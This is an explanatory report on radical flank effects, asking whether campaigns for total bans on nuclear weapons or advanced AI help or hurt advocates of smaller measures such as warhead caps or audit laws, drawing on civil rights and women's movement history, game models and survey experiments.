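# Do demands for a total ban help or hurt smaller measures? Radical flank effects in nuclear arms control and AI policy

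## What is a radical flank effect?

A radical flank effect is the influence that a political movement's more radical groups have on the standing or success of its more moderate ones. The effect is positive when the moderates do better than they would have without the radicals, and negative when they do worse. Sociologists developed the idea by studying American protest movements, especially the civil rights movement, but it also applies to campaigns against things people think are dangerous. In these campaigns, some people demand a total ban while others ask for a rule that limits the thing but leaves it in use. The question is whether a louder demand for a ban helps or hurts the people asking for the limited rule.

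Opponents of nuclear weapons have disagreed along these lines since the 1950s. Many worked for moderate measures, meaning limited rules such as an end to test explosions or a cap on warheads. Others made an absolutist demand, a call for complete prohibition that treats partial measures as insufficient. Two treaties reflect the division. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states and obliges its members to pursue disarmament negotiations, but sets no deadline. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), adopted by a vote of 122 states in 2017 and in force since 2021, prohibits nuclear weapons entirely for its members, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

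A similar division has emerged much faster over artificial intelligence. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Others with the same worries ask only that developers report accidents or admit outside auditors. A six-month pause falls well between a reporting duty and a ban.

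### Freeman and the women's movement

The phrase "radical flank" goes back to Jo Freeman, an American political scientist and early organiser of the women's movement. In her 1975 book *The Politics of Women's Liberation* she used it for the more revolutionary women's groups, next to which other feminists could look respectable. In an article of the same year, Freeman (1975) described the movement's two branches. The older branch included the National Organization for Women (NOW), which had officers, by-laws and a programme of lawsuits and lobbying. The younger branch, whose founders came out of the civil rights and youth movements, consisted of small autonomous groups of five to thirty women who rejected formal leadership.

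After a women's strike on 26 August 1970, NOW chapters often grew by 50 to 70 per cent. Freeman wrote that the newcomers, many of them housewives, preferred NOW to a women's liberation group because it was easier to find and seemed more respectable. Only the second reason, looking respectable by comparison, is a positive flank effect. Freeman did not try to estimate how much of the growth each reason accounted for.

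The younger groups also changed what NOW asked for. In 1969 and 1970 Betty Friedan, NOW's first president, was trying to drive lesbians out of the organisation. By 1973, after three years of argument in the feminist press, the small groups and many of its chapters, NOW's convention had resolved to support laws against discrimination based on sexual orientation. For this reason, Freeman saw the younger branch as an ideological vanguard. Her example complicates any simple before-and-after comparison of how "the moderates" fared, because their goals changed in the meantime.

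Three years after that article, Freeman (1978) recommended that some groups press and others conciliate, with none having to answer for the rest. She drew part of her evidence from the two American party conventions of 1976, which she had covered for a magazine. At the Democratic convention, a coalition of women wanted a rule that future delegations contain equal numbers of men and women. They had enough committee votes to force a floor fight, but by their own count they would have lost it. Jimmy Carter's campaign wanted to avoid a public quarrel, so it negotiated a compromise, which several hundred women then debated and accepted. At the Republican convention, five insiders who answered to no organised group sought only to keep the Equal Rights Amendment in the platform. It was the one women's issue that President Ford's campaign already supported. NOW had agreed to leave that convention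 so that its "pinko" reputation would not taint the insiders' work.

The comparison fits Freeman's advice, though the parties differed in other ways that could explain the result. By her account, for example, Republicans disliked anything that looked like a special interest group. Freeman also thought radicals could do harm, writing that people who act out their ideals without regard for circumstances drive away potential supporters. Her example was the Weather Underground, a small revolutionary group that carried out bombings in the 1970s.

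### Haines and the funding of civil rights

Herbert Haines, a sociologist at the State University of New York at Cortland, coined the full term and first studied the effect systematically. He disputed the popular view that the Black militants of the 1960s had done the civil rights movement more harm than good by provoking a white backlash. In 1984 he published an article on the funding of civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970, and in 1988 a book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream*, with figures going back to 1952. His main test was how the moderates' income from outside the movement changed as the militants became prominent. It should have fallen if the militants were hurting the moderates and risen if they were helping.

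*An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of Haines's book, describes its design. Haines ranked seven organisations from moderate to radical: the National Urban League, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council, Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). He then collected data on the funding each had received from individuals, churches, trade unions, foundations, corporations, clubs and government.

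The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957 onwards. The whole movement's income grew dramatically during the 1960s, although funding for SNCC and CORE, at the radical end, fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' income. The growth in the total gives his conclusion some support, because it suggests that the moderates gained more than the money donors had withdrawn from SNCC and CORE.

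The financial records are the weak point in Haines's evidence. Morgan pointed out that 46 per cent of the outside income in the book was estimated or missing, and that Haines needed three pages of footnotes to explain the gaps. SCLC and CORE had refused to disclose their complete accounts. This only partly undermines Haines, because his claim is mainly about the moderate organisations, whose records were much fuller. The reported fall in CORE's income is less certain. Morgan also complained that Haines never made clear how he chose his seven groups. Haines gave the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers an important part in frightening white America towards the moderates, yet neither appears in the income figures.

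Haines had a second kind of evidence, which Morgan treats more briefly. The Civil Rights Act and the Economic Opportunity Act of 1964, and the Voting Rights Act and the Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965, all passed during a racial crisis in which many Black Americans seemed to be giving up on gradual, legal methods. The laws answered old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League. Haines therefore counted them as positive flank effects, in which officials choosing between radical and moderate demands took the moderate ones. The Black Panther Party cannot have contributed to these laws, because it formed in October 1966, after all four had passed.

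### Radical demands and radical tactics

Whether a group counts as radical depends on who is judging it. Haines's encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects* ties the label to how legitimate relevant outsiders consider a group's objectives, rhetoric and tactics. White Americans once called the NAACP radical, then came to see it as moderate, partly because more radical groups had appeared. Two audiences can also judge the same demand differently at the same time. Abolishing nuclear weapons is ordinary foreign policy in Austria, one of the TPNW's leading sponsors, but a fringe position in Washington.

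Objectives and tactics need separating, because a group can be radical in one and not in the other. Freeman noticed this in the women's movement, where she thought the labels "reformist" and "radical" told an observer nothing relevant. Some of the so-called reformists had platforms that would have changed society beyond recognition, and many of the so-called radicals spent their time on educational work. Radical tactics are disruptive, illegal or violent methods, whatever the group using them wants. Crossing tactics with demands gives four combinations:

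| | Lawful tactics | Radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate measure** | Lobbying a parliament for a ceiling on warheads | Blockading an AI company's offices until it accepts outside audits |
| **Absolutist demand** | Collecting signatures for a treaty that abolishes nuclear weapons | Breaking into a missile factory and damaging warheads to demand abolition |

Much of the research doesn't separate radical demands from radical language and tactics. The militants of the later 1960s were radical in all three, so a donor who moved a cheque from SNCC to the Urban League might have been reacting to the words "Black Power", to a riot on the news, or to the militants' programme. Haines's income figures don't show which. Other studies define the effect by only one of the three. *The Radical Flank Revisited*, a study of activism against businesses, defines it by tactics. A positive effect means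 that groups with radical tactics make groups with moderate tactics look more reasonable, and a negative effect means that they make the moderates look just as extreme. Olzak and Ryo were more careful in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, where they treated variety of goals and variety of tactics separately when testing whether a more diverse movement does better.

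The distinction between radical demands and radical tactics matters for nuclear weapons and AI because most people who have demanded a total ban on either have used lawful means, such as petitions, marches, diplomacy and open letters. A finding about blockades may not apply to them. The best experiments find that radical demands and radical tactics affect moderates differently.

### What the moderates might gain or lose

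Researchers also differ over what they measure. At least five outcomes turn up in the literature, often under the single heading of "success":

- The moderates' reputation, as when new recruits thought NOW more respectable than the small groups.
- Their income, which was Haines's main yardstick.
- Public support for the policy they propose. People can dislike a group and still favour its proposal, so this needs its own measurement.
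- Official concessions, such as a meeting, a promise or a compromise text. Carter's agreement with the women delegates in 1976 belongs here.
- Lasting rules, such as a statute or a treaty in force. *Are You One of Those Women?* (2015) deals with an outcome of this kind, the campaign of Texas women from the late 1950s to the early 1970s for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment, and finds that conflict inside the movement could help by setting off a radical flank effect.

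A gain in one of these need not lead to a gain in another. Money is the clearest case, because donors have purposes of their own. According to *The Price of Civil Rights*, understanding a large shift in the NAACP's agenda earlier in the twentieth century means looking at its biggest funder at the time, the American Fund for Public Service. A moderate organisation can grow richer while its priorities move towards its donors', and its income figures would show only the benefit. Freeman warned of a different problem with concessions, that immediate gains meant as steps towards something larger often become ends in themselves. She thought this had happened to the nineteenth-century women's movement once it came to see the vote as the goal that would bring equality.

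Some studies measure outcomes that are not on the list. *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns* (2015) uses regression analysis to study campaigns with aims such as overthrowing a government or ending an occupation, and the outcomes it measures include state repression and the mobilisation of supporters. These are sensible measures for an uprising, but they are of little use to someone campaigning for a warhead ceiling or an audit law.

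### Better off than what?

The definition compares how the moderates fared with how they would have fared without the radicals, and nobody can observe the latter. Haines explains the NAACP's rising income in the 1960s by arguing that militants frightened donors into supporting it. But the moderate groups' early victories may instead have fuelled radical activity, by raising hopes that only more radical groups then seemed willing to meet. Televised police violence against peaceful marchers could also have brought donations to the NAACP and recruits to SNCC at the same time. Radical activity and moderate income would rise together in all three cases, but only the first is a positive flank effect.

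Knowing who gave the money helps only a little in judging whether militants led to the grants. The Rockefeller Archive Center reports that the Ford Foundation's largest civil rights grants in the late 1960s went to the National Urban League and the NAACP, and that the foundation preferred established organisations working in education and law. That preference might have been a reaction to the militants, but the foundation might equally have had it all along and would then have funded the Urban League even without them.

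Radical flank effects can also depend on conditions outside the movement. *Waves of Contention*, a comparison of the American civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements, finds that the radical flank had no positive effect before or at the peak of a wave of protest when state repression was significant. Repression may both harm the moderates and harden the radicals. If so, a researcher who ignores it may blame the radicals for harm the government caused.

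Experiments get around the difficulty by randomly assigning people to read about a radical group or not. This works for studying opinions, but researchers can't randomly assign abolition movements to nuclear powers. For treaties and statutes, the evidence has to come from the order of events, comparisons between countries, and what officials wrote at the time about why they made concessions.

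## How could a demand for a total ban help or hurt a smaller measure?

Suppose a parliament passes a law requiring AI companies to admit outside auditors, while protesters outside demand a ban on the technology. The protesters may have helped by making the audit law look mild, by getting the subject onto the parliament's agenda, or by worrying the government enough that it gave something to the people asking for less. Or they may have lost the law some votes without stopping it. The most important difference between these mechanisms is that some need a ban campaign that might win, while others work even if the campaign has no hope.

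### Contrast

Moderates can look more reasonable beside radicals, an effect known as contrast. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, break it into steps. Someone learns about a clearly extreme group, judges the next group against it, and finds the second group less extreme than they otherwise would have. Most people think of themselves as reasonable, so they identify more with a group that seems reasonable, and they tend to support groups they identify with. A person who assumes that everyone else disapproves of the radicals may also infer that everyone else approves of the moderates, and then find it easier to back them.

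These effects can occur even if the moderates change nothing and the radicals are unpopular, but the audience must know about both groups and be able to tell them apart. Timing probably matters too. Simpson and colleagues expect contrast mostly when people encounter the two groups close together in time, because after a longer gap a bad impression of one group may worsen their view of the other. A warhead ceiling that comes to a vote years after the abolitionist marches might therefore gain little from them.

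In a lawful campaign for a ban, the demand alone may also not provide enough contrast to make moderates look good. In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical tactics improved the moderates' image far more than radical aims did.

### Agenda-setting and the Overton window

Agenda-setting means getting officials to treat a subject as one they have to decide about. People often explain it through the Overton window, named after Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank. The window is the range of policies that a politician can support at a given time without seeming too extreme to win office. If campaigners keep demanding something far outside the window, the argument goes, the idea becomes familiar, and milder ideas that used to sit just outside move in. This differs from contrast, which makes a proposal look better beside another one, because a shift in the window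 lets politicians mention proposals they would previously have avoided.

Chenoweth and Schock (2015) write in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* that American employers and officials began to negotiate over collective bargaining and the eight-hour day only after more radical socialist labour organisations had mobilised in the early twentieth century. The radicals may have helped bring about the negotiations, but a labour movement that was growing for other reasons could have produced both the socialist organisations and the negotiations.

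The edges of the Overton window can be inferred only from which policies politicians support, so the window can be made to explain any outcome. If a limited rule passes after a ban campaign, the window must have moved, and if no rule passes, perhaps it hasn't moved yet. The idea can be tested only if someone measures beforehand which proposals politicians will discuss.

A campaign can also draw attention to the wrong subject. Chenoweth and Schock cite work by the political scientist Omar Wasow on American protest in the 1960s and 1970s. When nonviolent protest was more frequent, survey respondents tended to name civil rights as the country's most important issue, but when violent protest was more frequent, they tended to name "law and order". That finding concerns tactics rather than demands, but a lawful ban campaign could face a milder version of the problem if the public argued about whether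 the campaigners were cranks.

### Concessions to head off the radicals

Officials may also concede something to the moderates to weaken the radicals. Haines's example was the acceptance of trade unions, which looked better than dealing with workers who wanted to control production. Unlike contrast, this mechanism depends on officials' fear of what the radicals might achieve, and it can work without the public noticing.

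Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, modelled the idea as a game about internet privacy. Two firms sell a technology that tracks people for advertisers. A cooperative activist group can endorse one firm, and a confrontational group will attack the other. The firms compete for the endorsement by offering stronger privacy protections, which cost them revenue. In the simplest version, both firms face the same threatened harm h, the endorsement is worth r to either of them, and the activists favour neither. Each firm then offers r + h. Without the threat, each would offer only r, so a larger threat gets the cooperative group stronger protections.

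The researchers then had people play the four roles online, analysed 837 usable responses, and combined the players' choices in simulated games. Average offers rose with the threatened harm, but were $8 to $14 below the predicted $50, $65 and $72. The rise is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers had excluded any participant who offered less when the harm was greater. A more informative result is that the players' perceptions of the activists, including how extreme they seemed, had little effect on the bidding. Concessions can evidently grow without a contrast effect, at least when the payoffs are explicit and an attack on the losing firm is certain.

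Officials also need the freedom to make concessions. *The Radical Flank Revisited* examined opposition to American hydroelectric facilities from 1987 to 2019. The radical flank effect was stronger and the companies did worse where regulators had wide discretion, but the effect reversed and the companies did better where regulators had little. A likely reason is that regulators who must apply a fixed rule have nothing to offer the moderates, however worried they are about the radicals.

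A very large demand might frighten officials simply by showing determination. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) found something similar in a mathematical model of crises between states. A larger demand can convince an adversary that a state would fight for a better outcome, provided that both sides share the benefits of avoiding a conflict. This applies only partly to movements, because a state that makes a large demand also decides whether to fight, while the determination of a group that wants a ban reveals little about what a separate group asking for audits will do.

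### Assimilation, opposition and lost support

In assimilation, the reverse of contrast, the radicals' bad reputation spreads to the moderates. This can happen because the public doesn't distinguish between the groups. Simpson and colleagues point out that leaders of a counter-movement may also tie the moderates to the radicals on purpose. If a ban campaign is in the news, a company that dislikes an audit law can call the law a first step towards the ban. Violence makes assimilation much easier. Chenoweth and Schock summarise research on the American anti-abortion movement that found moderate organisations could benefit from their rigid allies' rhetoric but had to distance themselves once those allies turned violent.

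Countermobilisation, the organised opposition that a campaign provokes, can happen without any confusion. A company that would have tolerated an audit law, which only costs it money, has good reason to join a lobby against a ban that would end its business. Once the lobby has staff and a budget, it can fight the audit law as well. *Strength in Weakness*, a theoretical argument about radical flanks, holds that strong flanks are more likely to provoke a backlash and damage the whole movement's credibility, and that weak flanks are better at making the centre look moderate. This is a problem for anyone hoping to win concessions through fear, because a flank that can frighten a government can presumably frighten an industry too.

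A movement can also lose members and money by making radical demands. When NOW took up the Equal Rights Amendment, many members with ties to trade unions left (Ghaziani and Kretschmer 2019, *Infighting and Insurrection*). The amendment would have invalidated labour protections for working women that the unions had long defended. One participant at the conference wondered whether any members would remain. The damage came from the content of the demand rather than tactics, and it wasn't permanent, since NOW's chapters grew quickly after the 1970 strike.

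The effect on moderates' funding is less clear. Haines found that donors moved towards the moderates. In the privacy game, players in the cooperative role could pay to strengthen the confrontational group's campaign, and most did. Half gave $10, 17 per cent gave the maximum of $20, and 32 per cent gave nothing. Paying made sense because a stronger threat brought better offers. If a ban campaign frightens nobody, moving donations to it only leaves the moderates with less money.

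Finally, radicals can block a compromise. For example, a parliament of 100 members might have 45 who want a limited rule, 15 who want a ban and 40 who want neither. The rule passes by 60 to 40 if the ban's supporters vote for it, and fails by 45 to 55 if they join its opponents. Outside parliament, radicals can denounce the rule as a betrayal, which makes it harder for moderate leaders to accept.

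Radicals don't have to behave this way. Chenoweth and Schock list unwillingness to compromise as one of three traits scholars use to identify radicals, separately from a group's methods and the extent of the change it seeks. A group can consider a warhead ceiling insufficient and still vote for it. How an absolutist group treats partial measures may matter more to moderates than how much it demands.

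### Gupta's model

Devashree Gupta, a political scientist who studied splits in regional nationalist movements, put several of these possibilities into one framework in 2002. She proposed looking at what happens to the radicals as well as the moderates, which gives four outcomes:

| | Moderates gain | Moderates lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Radicals gain** | The whole movement grows stronger | Negative flank effect: the movement radicalises and drives moderates away |
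| **Radicals lose** | Positive flank effect: the movement moderates and wins mild concessions | The whole movement grows weaker |

In her terms, a positive flank effect is bad for the radicals. If an abolition campaign produces a warhead ceiling in this way, it helps the people who wanted the ceiling but sets back its own cause.

Gupta then described how a movement reaches each outcome, using a game with two moves. The moderates choose whether to distinguish themselves clearly from the radicals. The target, usually a government, chooses whether to concede. If it refuses, the result depends on its strength:

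| | Target concedes | Strong target refuses | Weak target refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moderates distinguish themselves** | Positive flank effect | Whole movement weaker | Negative flank effect |
| **Moderates do not** | Whole movement stronger | Whole movement weaker | Whole movement stronger |

These outcomes alone give the moderates no reason to distance themselves from the radicals. Whenever they gain after distancing themselves, they would also have gained by staying close, and if a weak target refuses to concede, distancing leaves them worse off. It can help them only if it makes the target more willing to concede. It may well do so, because a government can then reward the moderates without also rewarding the radicals.

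Rooney's *Harmony in Discord* (2024) sets out the five conditions behind Gupta's model. A flank effect can occur only if the movement is divided and outsiders recognise the division. Whether the effect is positive depends on how well the moderates can set themselves apart, how vulnerable the target is, and how much it would lose by conceding. Moderates can set themselves apart by condemning the radicals or working through established channels, but they risk reducing support for the whole movement. A government that concedes may have to spend money and change policy, and it may lose the support of its own voters.

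Rooney tested the conditions on the NAACP and the Black Panther Party between 1954 and 1970, although the Panthers formed only in 1966. *Waves of Contention* provides better evidence on distancing. It found that, where there was no state repression, moderates benefited from distancing themselves from radicals after the authorities had made concessions or after protest had peaked. In the Texas campaign for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment, moderate groups publicly separated themselves from the radicals and used the opportunity to appeal to political elites.

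### When does a government gain by conceding?

Gupta's target is either strong or weak, but a government facing a lawful ban campaign usually has to judge how likely the ban is. In an example made up for this report, a government would lose L = 10 under a full ban and M = 3 under a limited rule. It believes the chance of a ban is p0 if it refuses the rule and p1 if it accepts. If it refuses, its expected loss is p0 × L. If it accepts, it loses M for certain, plus an expected p1 × L because the ban may still come. The government therefore concedes only if (p0 − p1) × L is greater than M.

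| | Chance of a ban without the rule | Chance with the rule | Cost of conceding | Cost of refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule calms the campaign | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 5 | Concede |
| A ban was unlikely anyway | 0.2 | 0.05 | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 2 | Refuse |
| The rule looks like a step towards a ban | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 5 | Refuse |

A ban campaign with no chance of success (p0 = 0) gives the moderates no bargaining leverage, because the government has no risk of a ban to reduce. With these numbers, even a rule that ended any chance of a ban would be worth accepting only if that chance had been above 0.3. The calculation covers only the leverage that comes from the demand. Protesters with no hope of a ban can still do harm through blockades or bad publicity, and a government may make concessions to end it.

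A strong ban campaign isn't enough either, because the rule has to reduce the chance of a ban. If the radicals will carry on as before, p1 stays close to p0 and the government gains little by conceding. If they treat the rule as a first step toward a ban, p1 may rise above p0, as in the bottom row. Moderates can try to lower p1 by insisting that the rule is all they want, which is one reason distancing might work. But their promise does not bind the ban's supporters, and the government may not believe it.

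Contrast and agenda-setting can help the limited rule by lowering M. Suppose a ban campaign with no chance of success has made the rule seem sensible to voters, so that the government loses only 1 by accepting it. In the middle row, the government would then lose 1.5 by conceding and 2 by refusing, so it would accept a rule it had previously turned down. If the rule became popular enough to win votes, M would fall below zero and the government would want the rule even with no ban in prospect. Countermobilisation can raise M, because an industry that has organised against the ban can make the limited rule more politically damaging for any politician who supports it.

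The example treats a government as one person with settled beliefs, which a parliament isn't, and ignores the possibility that ministers want the rule for its own sake. It is still useful for checking claims that a demand for a ban created leverage, because anyone making such a claim should be able to explain why officials thought a ban was possible and why they expected the smaller measure to make it less likely.

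### Co-optation

Co-optation means that officials adopt a movement's language or a weakened version of its demand, and the movement loses support as a result. This can look like a success for the moderates, because they get some measure. But the measure may be weak, and the pressure that could have produced a stronger one is gone.

Suppose the government in the example above can also offer a voluntary code, which costs it only 1 and reduces the chance of a ban from 0.5 to 0.2. The expected cost of the code is 1 + 2 = 3, lower than 4 for the limited rule or 5 for refusal. The government will therefore choose the code, even though the campaign was strong enough to win the rule.

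Here radicals can help the moderates by rejecting the code. If they denounce it as a sham and keep their supporters, so that the chance of a ban falls only to 0.45, the government's loss under the code is 5.5 and the limited rule becomes its best option again. This works only if the radicals denounce the limited rule less fiercely than the code, because otherwise the government has no reason to offer either.

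Businesses have often responded to radical campaigns by creating their own standards, and Baron and colleagues give several examples. Under pressure from supporters of the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, the American timber industry set up its own scheme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, with several non-governmental organisations. Clothing and footwear companies facing a union-backed campaign against sweatshops helped to found the Fair Labor Association with moderate groups. After the Rainforest Action Network targeted Citigroup over the projects it financed, Citigroup and three other banks created the Equator Principles, standards for such lending. A decade later, 80 banks in 34 countries had adopted them.

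The spread of the Equator Principles could count as a large gain for a moderate measure, or as a way for banks to avoid binding law. Which one it was depends on what the standards changed in practice and whether legislation could have passed. The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s raises the same question about governments.

Co-optation doesn't always end the pressure permanently. Shelef and Shelef (2013) argue in *Democratic Inclusion and Religious Nationalists in Israel* that a radical party that moderates after entering government becomes harder to distinguish from larger mainstream parties and may lose voters to them. Its moderation also leaves room for hardliners to form a new radical flank. Campaign organisations that settle for a weak measure may face similar problems.

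### How to tell the mechanisms apart

Chenoweth and Schock note that a radical flank can help and harm the same campaign at once, leaving no visible net effect. Counting the smaller measures that pass during ban campaigns therefore won't identify the mechanism. That requires evidence from the point at which each mechanism would operate.

If the effect is contrast, people who have heard of both the moderates and the group demanding a ban should rate the same moderate proposal as less extreme than people who have heard only of the moderates do, whether or not the ban has any chance of passing. If it is assimilation, they should rate the proposal as more extreme, especially if they cannot tell the groups apart. Agenda-setting should increase hearings, bills and press coverage on the subject before opinion about any particular proposal changes.

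If officials make concessions because they fear a ban, we would expect them to offer more as the campaign for it gains ground and to lose interest when it collapses, even if public opinion about the moderates stays the same. Private papers are the best source, because officials have reason to deny in public that pressure moved them and campaigners have reason to claim that it did. A minister's note that a limited rule would weaken the campaign for a ban would be strong evidence that the demand for a ban helped the smaller measure, and a note that the rule would only encourage the campaigners would be equally strong evidence that the demand hurt the measure.

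Countermobilisation ought to show up in the founding dates and spending of opposing lobbies. An industry group that was already fighting the limited rule before anyone demanded a ban was not reacting to the ban campaign. Membership lists and accounts can show whether the same people moved from one organisation to another, and roll-call votes can show whether the ban's supporters defeated a compromise. The signs of co-optation are a measure that requires little of its target, followed by a fall in the movement's membership and income while stronger proposals were still under discussion.

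All of this evidence needs dates to show whether the radicals acted before the moderates succeeded, because a moderate group's success can also provoke radicals, as it may have done in the civil rights movement.

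## What do experiments and surveys show?

Most experiments on radical flanks test contrast and assimilation. Participants read about either a radical group or a milder one with the same cause, then say how much they support a moderate group. This measures the moderates' reputation and sometimes public support for policies. It can't measure the leverage that comes from a government's fear of a ban, because the respondents have no power to make concessions.

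### Demands and tactics tested separately

Simpson and colleagues ran the experiments most directly relevant to lawful ban campaigns, varying a group's demands and its tactics independently. Their animal rights experiment had 1,116 participants, and their climate change experiment had 1,656.

Each participant first read one of four descriptions of a fictional group, the flank, which had either moderate or radical demands and either moderate or radical tactics. Everyone then read the same description of a second fictional group, which was moderate.

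In the animal rights experiment, the moderate group, "People Against Cruelty to Animals", held demonstrations to raise awareness of how farms treat animals. The flank had either moderate or radical demands. With moderate demands, it was called "Americans Against Animal Cruelty" and wanted better conditions on factory farms and less meat eating. With radical demands, it was called "No Animals for Food" and wanted people to stop consuming animals altogether. The flank's members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic and meat producers' offices, threw blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers.

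In the climate experiment, the radical group was called "Climate Action Today". In some versions it wanted to phase out fossil fuels for cars and buildings over 15 years, and in others it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its activists either marched and taught, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The moderate group, "Global Warming Warning", lobbied governments, organised petitions and peaceful demonstrations, and ran local training programmes.

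The table shows the moderate group's average ratings. Each p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tactics or the demands had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

| Flank that participants read about first | Animal rights: support (out of 7) | Animal rights: identification (out of 7) | Climate: support (out of 100) | Climate: identification (out of 100) | Climate: willingness to act (out of 100) |
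|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate demands, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 3.89 | 68.44 | 52.55 | 48.62 |
| Moderate demands, radical tactics | 5.32 | 4.36 | 73.52 | 58.19 | 53.44 |
| Radical demands, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 4.28 | 70.19 | 55.01 | 49.14 |
| Radical demands, radical tactics | 5.17 | 4.52 | 72.80 | 59.81 | 52.85 |
| *p-value for tactics* | 0.019 | below 0.01 | 0.005 | below 0.001 | 0.008 |
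| *p-value for demands* | 0.717 | 0.011 | 0.707 | 0.170 | 0.984 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 out of 7 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.31 to 73.15 out of 100 in the climate experiment, averaged over both kinds of demand. Both effects were small, about 0.14 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average.) The effects didn't depend on whether participants were Republicans, Democrats or independents.

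Radical demands had no significant effect on support in either experiment. In the animal rights experiment, they increased identification with the moderate group and affected participants' estimates of how much other people supported its aims. In the climate experiment, they had no significant effect on anything people thought about the moderates.

### What this means for a lawful ban campaign

A lawful campaign for a total ban corresponds to the third row of the table. The moderates did better in that row than in the first, where the flank was moderate in both respects, by 0.22 points in the animal rights experiment and 1.75 points in the climate experiment. Both differences could easily be due to chance. If the four versions had about equal numbers of readers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the climate difference runs from roughly −2 to +5.5 points, so the true effect could be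 slightly harmful, or larger than the average gain from radical tactics.

Averaging over both kinds of tactics gives a tighter estimate of about 0.5 points for radical demands, plus or minus about 2.7. Demands therefore probably matter less than tactics, at least as this experiment described them. But the descriptions were not equally strong. Radical tactics raised participants' ratings of how radical the climate flank's tactics were from 26 to 72 out of 100, while radical demands raised the ratings of its demands only from 40 to 66. If support for the moderates rose in proportion to these ratings, radical demands would add about 2 points, which the experiment could not reliably distinguish from zero.

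Simpson and colleagues suspect that people outside a movement give more weight to its tactics than to its stated aims, because tactics have already happened, while organisations often word their aims to make a good impression. If so, an open letter would give the public little to contrast with the moderates.

Participants in the animal rights experiment did notice the radical demands, which cut support for the group making them from 4.46 to 2.53. Radical tactics caused a smaller fall, from 3.94 to 2.99. The demands did not change support for the moderates much in either direction. This is reassuring for an organisation that wants AI audits and worries about sharing a cause with people who want a ban, but discouraging for absolutists who hope that their demand alone will make audits look reasonable.

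Radical tactics may also have helped the moderates less when the flank's demands were radical too. They added 0.42 points in the animal rights experiment and 5.1 in the climate experiment when the demands were moderate, but only 0.05 and 2.6 when the demands were radical. The difference between the two gains wasn't significant in either experiment (p = 0.064 and p = 0.366), so the pattern needs a larger test.

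### Limits of the two experiments

Every participant read about another group before reading about the moderates. The experiments therefore compared a radical flank with a second moderate group, and no condition presented the moderates alone. A movement in which a ban campaign has just appeared might differ from both conditions tested.

Participants also read the descriptions of the moderate and radical groups within minutes of each other, which made them more likely to contrast the two. Nobody in the experiments tried to link the moderates to the radicals, as a hostile industry might, and the moderates said nothing about the radicals.

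The evidence on why radical tactics affect support for moderates is weaker than the evidence that they do. Participants who had read about radical tactics rated the moderates as less radical and identified with them more. A statistical analysis was consistent with the first change causing the second, and the second increasing support. But the researchers measured these attitudes and did not manipulate them, so participants may have identified with the moderates because they already supported them. In the climate experiment, participants who had read about radical tactics also thought that other people supported the moderates more. Once the researchers controlled for this, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support was negative, which suggests that some assimilation occurred alongside a larger contrast effect.

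The most important limit of these experiments for judging smaller measures is that they mainly measured support for an organisation. A person can think better of Global Warming Warning without wanting a new climate law. The researchers also asked about wider matters, such as eating less meat and a set of climate policies. Radical tactics had no effect on these answers in the animal rights experiment, and the researchers found no sign that they lowered support in the climate experiment. Nothing suggests, however, that radical tactics increased support for these wider goals as they did for the moderate group.

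### Attempts to repeat the result

In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) ran two similar studies using invented newspaper articles about a larger and a smaller protest group. Some participants read that both groups were peaceful, others that both were violent, and others that the larger was peaceful and the smaller violent. The description of a peaceful or violent group stayed the same regardless of how the other group behaved. The flank was radical only in its methods, not in its demands.

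The British study, with 485 participants, concerned a university that was cutting the sustainable food at its catered events. The peaceful group, PlanetVeg, demonstrated and emailed staff and students. In the violent version, members of the smaller group, SuperGreens, harassed people who showed no interest in their petition, and a security guard was injured at their demonstration. Support for PlanetVeg was 3.36 out of 7 when SuperGreens was peaceful and 4.12 when it was violent, a difference of 0.50 standard deviations. That is more than three times the effect Simpson and colleagues found.

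The American study, with 455 participants, found instead that contrast hurt the violent group without clearly helping the peaceful one. Its two groups, Green Uintah and Stop Fracking, both wanted a ban on fracking in Uintah County. When Stop Fracking rioted and vandalised the mayor's house, support for the peaceful Green Uintah rose only from 3.56 to 3.83, a difference that could be due to chance. Support for the violent group was 2.70 when both groups were violent and 1.91 when the other group was peaceful. Because the peaceful group also wanted a ban, this study comes closest to showing how violent allies affect a lawful campaign for a total ban, and they didn't measurably reduce support for it.

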